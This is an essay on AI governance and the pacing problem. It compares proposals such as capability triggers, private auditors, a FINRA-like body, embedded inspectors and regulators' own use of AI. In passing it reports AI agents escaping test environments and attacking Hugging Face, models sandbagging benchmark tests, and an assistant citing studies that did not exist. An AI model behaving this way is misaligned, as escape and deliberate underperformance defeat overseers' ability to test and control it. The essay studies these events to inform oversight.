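Delay has so far hindered good oversight, but Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that it has also allowed flawed institutions to survive. Human societies want incompatible things, such as economic growth and a stable climate, or national sovereignty and global rules. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under a few reasonable conditions, no voting method can always combine people's rankings of the options into one consistent ranking. Societies have lived with such contradictions because decisions took time, information moved slowly, and a failure in one place seldom spread everywhere. Officials could postpone a conflict for decades.

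On this view, AGI would remove those buffers without adding new conflicts. It would speed up decisions and tie markets, politics and security more closely together, so long-standing contradictions would become crises faster than institutions could adapt. Sornette and colleagues give the example of the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to each other within milliseconds helped drive American share prices down by about 9% and back up in just over half an hour.

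The flash crash supports the argument about speed, since no official could have intervened in time, but it is weaker evidence that oversight falls behind permanently. A futures exchange's automatic five-second pause helped to stop the fall, and within about five weeks the US securities regulator had approved rules that halt trading in a share that moves too sharply. Both measures put some delay back into trading. Sornette and colleagues recommend adding delay to AI decisions too, with mandatory waiting times and several approvals before any that are large or irreversible.

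They also concede that more powerful tools need not destabilise a society, because in simple contests everyone may get the tools and the balance may return. They think real politics and business are too complicated for this, but they give no way to measure when a contest becomes too complicated. They expect a global upheaval around 2050, give or take 20 years, but this forecast extrapolates long-run growth curves and deserves little weight. The argument is most convincing about existing institutions that rely on slowness, though nobody planned it. For example, a planning office that copes with 50 objections a month because few people have time to write one could receive 50,000 once an AI agent writes them.

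### Is AGI a myth?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks arguments of this kind start from a fiction. In *The Myth of AGI*, Mueller disputes the ideas that a machine can have general intelligence, that machines have goals and a wish to survive, and that better calculation brings unlimited physical power. Mueller thinks the myth does harm because it leads governments to prepare for one almighty machine when they should be governing particular uses of software, data and computers, for which they already have many laws.

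A review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) lends this some support. It covered 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little backing, including speculative calculations of tipping points. Few of the papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. However, the search dates from September 2024, before the incidents of 2026, and it excluded work published outside journals, which includes much of the technical research on AI safety.

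Mueller is right about physical power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed servers, stolen passwords and an internet connection, and people were able to cut off their access. He may also be right that machines do not want anything, but this matters less than it seems, because Hugging Face had to do the same cleanup whether or not OpenAI's agents "wanted" the answers. The objection to generality depends on how AGI is defined. If it means AI that matches experts across most intellectual work, it needs no mysterious essence, and the leading models have been moving towards it task by task.

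The objection most weakens the argument of Sornette and colleagues, which depends on AGI arriving. It is less of a problem for Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument requires AI to be cheaper and better than people at most jobs. It hardly affects the Pentagon example, because a chatbot from 2025 caused those difficulties. Bareis and colleagues themselves want researchers to study how societies come to depend on privately owned infrastructure, and entrenchment means this kind of dependence.

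The EU's delay slightly supports Mueller's claim about distortion, because the EU postponed its rules on AI in hiring and credit scoring but not its duties on the most capable general-purpose models. But missing technical standards explain most of the delay, and the same law contains both sets of rules, so worry about powerful models did not stop legislators from regulating ordinary ones.

### The record of late recovery

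A stronger objection is that governments have caught up in the past. Medicines, cars, aircraft, lead and the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer all spread before governments controlled them, and in each case somebody could have said that the industry had grown too important to regulate. A forecaster who knew only this record would expect governments to catch up with AI too. Oversight of AI has also started earlier than it did for cars or medicines, so governments have less catching up to do.

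But the regulators in these recoveries had advantages that AI regulators may not have. Lead's toxicity did not change between 1924 and 1975, so evidence gathered slowly was still good when regulators used it, whereas a finding about a frontier model can be out of date within a year. Refiners and chemical companies also had substitutes to sell. And petrol regulators did not depend on the product they regulated, while AI regulators may soon need AI to read the evidence, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack already did.

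The list also leaves out the failures. Governments agreed in 1992 to limit greenhouse gases, and yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Governments understood the problem, but nearly everything ran on fossil fuels, good substitutes were expensive for decades, and a country that moved first paid more than its share. There is no evidence so far that AI is as deeply embedded as oil and coal. If it becomes so, with countries competing over it, climate policy is a better guide than the phase-out of leaded petrol.

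### Switching off the data centres

Governments can also physically shut down AI systems. Frontier AI runs in large data centers that use a great deal of electricity, and a handful of companies own most of them. A state that can send police to a data center or order a power company to disconnect it can stop the machines inside within hours. Anthropic and OpenAI both took models offline at short notice in the summer. One could argue that talk of permanent loss of control is exaggerated as long as this is possible.

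The argument is right about physical power, and it shows that institutions have not already lost control for good. But governments hold this power unequally. The US and China could shut down most frontier computing, while a government elsewhere could cut off its own users but could not stop a model running abroad. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, and smaller ones run on hardware that no inspector would notice. These gaps weaken the remedy but do not eliminate it, because training and running the strongest models still takes thousands of specialised chips.

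Cost is the more serious limit. Japan got almost 30% of its electricity from nuclear power when the Fukushima reactors melted down in March 2011. Fourteen months later it had no reactor running. It burned more imported gas and oil, asked people to use less electricity and accepted higher bills. This shows that a disaster can make a society bear far more than anyone would have predicted, but Japan already had the gas and oil plants. The equivalent for AI is people who can still do the work and organisations that can still run without it. Most employers had both in 2026, so a shutdown would have been expensive but bearable. It would cost much more once hospitals, banks and ministries had gone ten years without training anyone to do the jobs they had given to AI.

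## Ways to make oversight faster

AI becomes harder to give up as people come to depend on it, so most reformers try to shorten the steps before an order takes effect. Nearly all of their proposals copy something a government or an industry has already tried.

| Proposal | Step it mainly shortens | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Broad statutes and codes of practice | Getting legal power, and keeping rules current | US air pollution limits |
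| Capability triggers | Deciding to use the power | US unemployment benefits |
| Private auditors and regulators | Understanding a model | Company accounts, stockbroking |
| Inspectors inside companies | Seeing what happens | Nuclear plants, banks |
| AI in the regulator's own work | Understanding, and drafting rules | Drug reviews, public consultations |

### Rules that change without a new statute

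A legislature can pass a broad statute and leave an agency to fill in the details. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits on common pollutants to protect public health, and since 1977 the agency has had to review those limits every five years. Congress doesn't have to vote on each limit, which removes one source of delay. But the agency has often missed the five-year deadline, sometimes acting only after somebody sued.

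Several American proposals would let government agencies set standards for AI. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a plan by Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, under which the government's standards agency would write safety standards for AI that could cause a catastrophe. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two House members published in June 2026, would authorise the Commerce Secretary to set minimum quality standards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026). Agencies would still have to go through the usual slow rulemaking procedure. In 2024 the Supreme Court also told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so an agency that stretches a vague AI law to cover a new kind of system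 could lose in court years later.

Delegation also reduces democratic control, because voters can remove a legislator but not the official who sets a threshold. How much it does so depends on what happens when the legislature does nothing. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold, and the change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for longer. Under a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the AI systems the bill covers. But according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which the president would normally also have to sign. California's SB 53 is closer to the federal bill, since a state department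 recommends new definitions every year and only the legislature can adopt them.

The European default seems better for a technical number that goes out of date within a year or two. It would be harder to defend for decisions about which uses of AI to ban, because those are not technical and do not change every few months.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is an important trial of a faster way to make rules. The AI Act says little about how developers should manage systemic risk and leaves the detail to a code. Independent experts began drafting the code with about a thousand participants on 30 September 2024, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The drafting still took only a little over nine months, compared with 38 months for the Act. Signing is voluntary, but signatories are presumed to comply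 with the Act, which gives developers a strong reason to sign.

Some of the speed came from leaving hard questions to the companies, such as what counts as an adequate justification for the risk they accept. For the next revision, Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where developers make value judgments, such as when to stop testing. Each developer would state what it decided at each point and why. The office could then compare developers and ask any outlier to explain itself, without having to decide which answer is right. This seems to require little work, which would suit an office with few staff, although a company could give well-written but weak reasons at every point.

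Codes also move decisions away from elected politicians. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote a letter complaining that a draft of the code made optional some risk assessments they believed the law required. They called this undemocratic, but they had no vote on the text.

### Expiry dates

A law with an expiry date forces the legislature to revisit it. The Great American AI Act would override some state laws, but only for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Three years is a long time at the pace of recent AI progress, since a capability that doubles every four months would grow about 500-fold over that period.

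Expiry dates can also end useful rules by accident. A 2015 US law protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with the government and each other. Despite support from both parties, it lapsed when its ten-year limit ran out on 30 September 2025, because Congress was stuck in a budget fight. Congress revived it six weeks later for less than three months. Expiry dates work well if legislatures reliably act on time, but the pacing problem exists largely because they don't.

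### A trigger, from measurement to obligation

A legislature can avoid some delays by deciding in advance what will happen when a measurement reaches a certain level. The US has a programme that gives unemployed people extra weeks of benefits this way, so nobody has to pass a bill in the middle of a recession. In its basic form, payments start in a state when its insured unemployment rate averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. Liu wants similar triggers for robots, so that retraining and other help would start when the data showed that machines were changing people's work.

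For frontier models, the clearest proposal comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests a new American standards body, and the trigger would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a score for each.
2. A model that reaches the scores counts as "Frontier-class", and its developer as a "Frontier Lab".
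3. The developer gives the body the model up to 30 days before release.
4. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards.
5. At first, taking part is voluntary. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the US.
6. The body revises the tests, perhaps every quarter, and drops those that have become too easy.

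Suppose one benchmark were UK AISI's hardest simulated network, and a model met the threshold by taking it over in at least five of ten runs. The duties would have begun with GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in every run it completed, and not with GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded. Legislators would not have needed to predict when the jump would happen or how much computation would produce it. If the tests are revised quarterly, they are at most three months old, and a capability that doubles every four months grows by a factor of about 1.7 in that time.

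The result is less certain for models near the line. A model that succeeds 40% of the time has a 37% chance of wrongly crossing it by succeeding in at least five of ten runs, and one that succeeds 60% of the time has a 17% chance of wrongly falling short. With a hundred runs and a line at fifty, each error has a less than 3% chance of happening. The body would therefore need a lot of computing power, and a law would have to say how many runs count and who pays for them.

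AI benchmarks are easier to manipulate than unemployment figures because developers can influence their models' scores. A developer that wants to avoid the label can train a model to do slightly worse on the known tests or to refuse the tasks, so the rule must state how to score refusals. Hassabis proposes that the body first write tests with developers, then develop its own and keep them secret. A model that recognises a test may also hold back without being trained to. Because the duty starts before release, the trigger would miss a model that a company only uses internally.

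Triggers also become outdated, as the compute thresholds did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that lawmakers provide a way to replace a trigger's metric as well as update its threshold value. Caputo warns against writing too much detail into law, because detailed rules become a hindrance when the technology changes direction.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes regulating the company instead of the model, because developers change their models almost weekly and may soon have models that never stop learning. Regulation would cover the company's research practices and the models it uses internally. This addresses the problem of internal use well. However, it gives up the main attraction of a capability trigger, because the law would have to identify companies some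 other way, such as by revenue, and could miss a small company with a dangerous model.

### Regulatory markets

Private bodies can pay market salaries and change their methods without asking a legislature, so they might understand new models faster than an agency can. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". A government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would take away the licence of any that failed.

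Holding private regulators to targets could work well for frequent harms, such as errors by medical chatbots, because the government could count them. Rare disasters are harder to measure. If the target were a yearly risk of catastrophe below 1% for each developer, the government would need about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the regulators had met it. With five developers, that would take 60 years. The government would instead have to judge the regulators by their methods, which requires the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

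In Ball's voluntary version, the government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, and a developer could choose to submit to one. In exchange, the developer would get protection from lawsuits over harm done by customers who misuse its models. Ball compares this to the position of telephone companies, which fraud victims cannot sue just because a swindler used the phone. The protection would not cover what a model does by itself. More than a year before the break-in at Hugging Face, Ball gave the example of an OpenAI model that escapes from its test environment and defrauds people online, and thought that OpenAI should probably be liable.

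Developers could choose the most lenient oversight body. Ball's framework includes safeguards against this, but because joining is voluntary, it has a second problem. A developer will join only if protection from lawsuits over misuse is worth more to it than the cost of the oversight. That protection is worth little if such lawsuits rarely succeed, so the most careless developer can stay out. If they often succeed, the protection is valuable because it deprives victims of compensation.

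### Auditors that developers pay

Audits are the first form of private oversight that lawmakers have adopted. Illinois's yearly audits start in 2028, and California will soon begin to designate and supervise independent organisations that verify AI risks. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, under the White House accord, six companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start a month before the standards are set. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, so the companies' auditors could examine different things.

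The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a similar plan by OpenAI, arguing that the audits would rely on techniques nobody has yet developed. It adds that with only about five leading developers, the government could assess them itself, faster and more independently. The small number of developers makes this second argument persuasive. Accounting needs private auditors because thousands of companies publish accounts, while a single competent agency could examine five AI developers. The case for private auditors depends on the agency being unable to hire enough experts, but the auditors would have to recruit from the same small pool of people, most of whom already work for the developers, as Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

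How evaluators are paid is a separate problem. Under Anthropic's leaked bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check each developer periodically. If they found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists, they would have 72 hours to tell the department. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, CNA reported. That rules out paying more for a favorable result, but an evaluator that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Before 2008, credit-rating agencies did not get higher fees for higher ratings, but banks could take their mortgage securities to another agency, and many top-rated securities turned out to be nearly worthless.

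In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a field experiment with the state's regulator on 473 plants, changing this system for about half of them for two years. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less. The factories were small, and pollution is much easier to measure than the risk of a model escaping, but none of these changes is specific to pollution. A law could make AI developers pay into a fund and let a public body choose the auditor, which neither Anthropic's bill nor the accord does.

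### A FINRA for AI

Hassabis's standards body would follow the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 American securities firms. FINRA is a private organisation funded by its member firms. It writes rules, examines firms and can expel them, and a firm must join it or a similar body before selling securities to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. Hassabis wants the industry to provide most of the new body's money, so that it could afford first-rate staff and large-scale testing, and wants independent technical experts on its board. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough.

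The idea moved quickly at first. In July, Hassabis told Axios that the body should ideally be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same model, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. In early December it was still a proposal.

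Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object that FINRA works only because it has established law and a federal agency behind it. It enforces securities laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century, and federal courts have tied its legitimacy closely to the SEC's supervision. AI has no such statute or agency. The paper also quotes the campaign group Better Markets, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under SEC supervision.

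The objection is right about the missing law but a little unfair to Hassabis, who asks for federal oversight and expects the tests to become compulsory. A body that began with voluntary tests could still find flaws in its first year, as UK AISI did. The small membership is a more serious weakness. An AI body with five members could lose a fifth of its income if one left, while FINRA doesn't depend much on any single broker.

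American nuclear companies founded their own inspection body in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and its inspectors have a good reputation. The arrangement worked because each company knew that another accident anywhere could close all their plants, and because a federal regulator could shut down any plant its owner neglected. After the summer of 2026, AI developers may see a similar shared threat, but they have no regulator with comparable power.

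### Inspectors inside companies

An inspector who works in the developer's offices does not have to wait for a report. Hungary set out the most ambitious plan of this kind in a discussion paper in October 2026. An EU Frontier AI Safety Team would join developers while they build and test their models, assess the risks, and have the power to slow or stop work on a model it judged too dangerous, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian technology minister, told reporters on 1 December that companies' voluntary promises were not enough.

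Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that senators from both parties had discussed letting the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test companies' products. The SAFE AI Act goes further because its embedded evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, as *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains. This would close the gap that Hassabis's trigger leaves. The two rival bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

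An inspector at OpenAI could have heard in May that the company's agents were getting onto the internet, and warned other developers. But the inspector would have needed to recognise this as a warning sign and to be at work at the right time. The agents first took data from Hugging Face in July, when it was Friday evening in San Francisco.

Giving inspectors live access to developers' monitoring alerts and having a few inspectors on call would make more sense than keeping one on duty around the clock for each developer. Round-the-clock cover takes about five staff per developer, since a week has 168 hours and people take holidays. Covering five developers would take about 25, or two thirds of the EU AI Office's safety unit.

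The New York Fed's supervisors deferred to the banks they sat in, so embedded inspectors need some protection against growing too close to the company. The US nuclear regulator currently limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant, and they report to the agency's regional office. Another problem with Hungary's plan is that most of the laboratories are in the US. The EU could bar developers from selling in Europe unless they admitted the team, but the White House would probably object, since it did not want UK AISI to see new models before US agencies had.

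### AI working for the regulator

If AI lets developers work faster, it could do the same for their overseers. The evidence from actual use is encouraging for sorting and reading. In 2025 the British government used a tool called Consult on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The tool grouped them by theme in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. In 2017 an SEC official reported that software reading investment advisers' filings was five times better than chance at finding language that merited a referral to the enforcement staff. If misconduct is rare, that still leaves plenty of false alarms, so people have to read whatever the software flags.

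AI tools have a worse record on tasks that require factual accuracy. The US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, after a pilot in which one reviewer said that three-day tasks had taken minutes. The next month, CNN reported that employees said Elsa had cited studies that did not exist. Reviewers may save little time if they have to check every reference, but without those checks they may approve a drug based on invented evidence.

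Some officials want AI to write the rules too. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Drafting is only part of the delay. Suppose a rule takes 24 months, with ten spent on reading, analysis and drafting, and 14 on public comments, other agencies and the courts. AI that did its part ten times faster would cut the total to 15 months. A capability that doubles every four months would grow about 13-fold in that time, instead of 64-fold in 24 months. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 14 months would remain. Those steps exist so that people affected by a rule can object to it, and people need time to read a rule before they can object.

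AI can help regulators keep up with AI companies only if they have enough money to run it. OpenAI's improved monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors. If outside monitoring needs a similar ratio, a regulator's computing budget would have to grow as fast as the industry's, and no legislature increases an agency's budget several-fold every year. Developers would have to fund the monitoring through a compulsory fee proportional to the computing power they use.

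A regulator that uses AI may also come to depend on the companies it oversees. The reviewers of the Hugging Face attack had to use a model that had taken part in it. If an agency's AI checker misses 10% of problems and a second, independent checker also misses 10%, together they miss only 1%. If both come from the same developer and share the same blind spots, together they may still miss 10%. An agency can reduce this risk by using models from several developers, running open-weight models on its own computers, and planting known faults to see which its checkers find. It should also keep some staff who can do the work without AI, since a developer or a president could cut off the service, as Pentagon staff discovered.

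### The stock market's five weeks

Regulators can act quickly under the right conditions, as they did after the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Four days later, SEC chair Mary Schapiro met the heads of the stock exchanges. The exchanges proposed a rule on 18 May, and the SEC approved it on 10 June. The rule required every exchange to stop trading a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved by 10% within five minutes.

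The exchanges already had a legal duty to regulate their own markets and a standing procedure for sending new rules to the SEC, so Congress did not have to act. Everyone agreed on how to measure a share price, second by second. The exchanges wanted the rule because the crash had forced them to cancel thousands of trades made at absurd prices. A mistaken pause would delay trading by only five minutes. The SEC approved the rule only as a trial until 10 December, which made it easier to accept before anyone fully understood the crash. The official explanation came out on 30 September, almost four months after the rule.

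Acting so early had a drawback. On 24 August 2015, when the market fell sharply at the opening, a revised version of the rule set off nearly 1,300 trading pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, and the pauses made it harder to work out what the funds were worth. The SEC was also much slower to improve its own monitoring of the market. It proposed a database of every order and trade in May 2010, the month of the flash crash, but brokers didn't begin reporting to it until June 2020.

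Most of the conditions are missing for AI. Developers have no standing body with the power to write rules for all of them, and they do not agree on how to measure danger. But a narrow rule might meet enough of the conditions. For example, if an agent gets onto the internet from a test that should be sealed, the developer could be required to stop the test at once and report the incident within a day. Developers can detect this fairly well, a pause loses some computing time, and a false alarm does little harm. Such a rule could have stopped some of OpenAI's runs in May. The SAFE AI Act has somewhat similar priorities, because the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, long before most of the act's other measures start.

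### Regulatory debt

Ramzanali and Lenhart think the rush for quick fixes will make good oversight harder. They compare it to technical debt in programming, where bad patches made to meet a deadline slow down every later addition. Governments, they argue, build up regulatory debt when they stretch laws written for other purposes instead of passing new ones, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June. In their view, state transparency laws, private auditors and a FINRA for AI would all need the support of a capable public agency, which does not exist.

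Ramzanali and Lenhart's main evidence is the history of American privacy law. In 1973 a government committee proposed general principles, including a ban on secret databases and a right for people to correct their own records. Congress applied the principles to federal agencies in 1974 but not to companies. It then passed narrow laws in response to particular scandals, including a 1988 law on video rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. The principles became the basis of data protection laws around the world, but the US still has no general privacy law for companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing and deal with competition and data.

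Patches can last for fifty years, but the history doesn't show that they caused the delay. Companies lobbied against a general privacy law, and might well have defeated one in 1990 even if Congress had never passed a law on video rental records. Patches can also grow into something better. Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933 as a temporary six-month fund, extended it, and made it permanent in 1935, and it still protects American savers. The SEC's 2010 rule for pausing share trading was also a patch, and the agency replaced it with a more careful rule within three years. Both patches had an end date, so Congress and the SEC had to revisit them.

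A new agency would also take time. Even the quick ones have taken a year to open after Congress agreed to them, and Congress has not agreed to this one. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary now and that any one of the current approaches may be better than nothing, so they differ from supporters of quick fixes mostly over what should come next. Their warning applies best to fixes that prevent others from fixing the problem, such as a federal law that overrides the states before a capable federal regulator exists. That law would remove the only binding US rules aimed at frontier developers, and even if it expired after three years, the rules would be gone until then.
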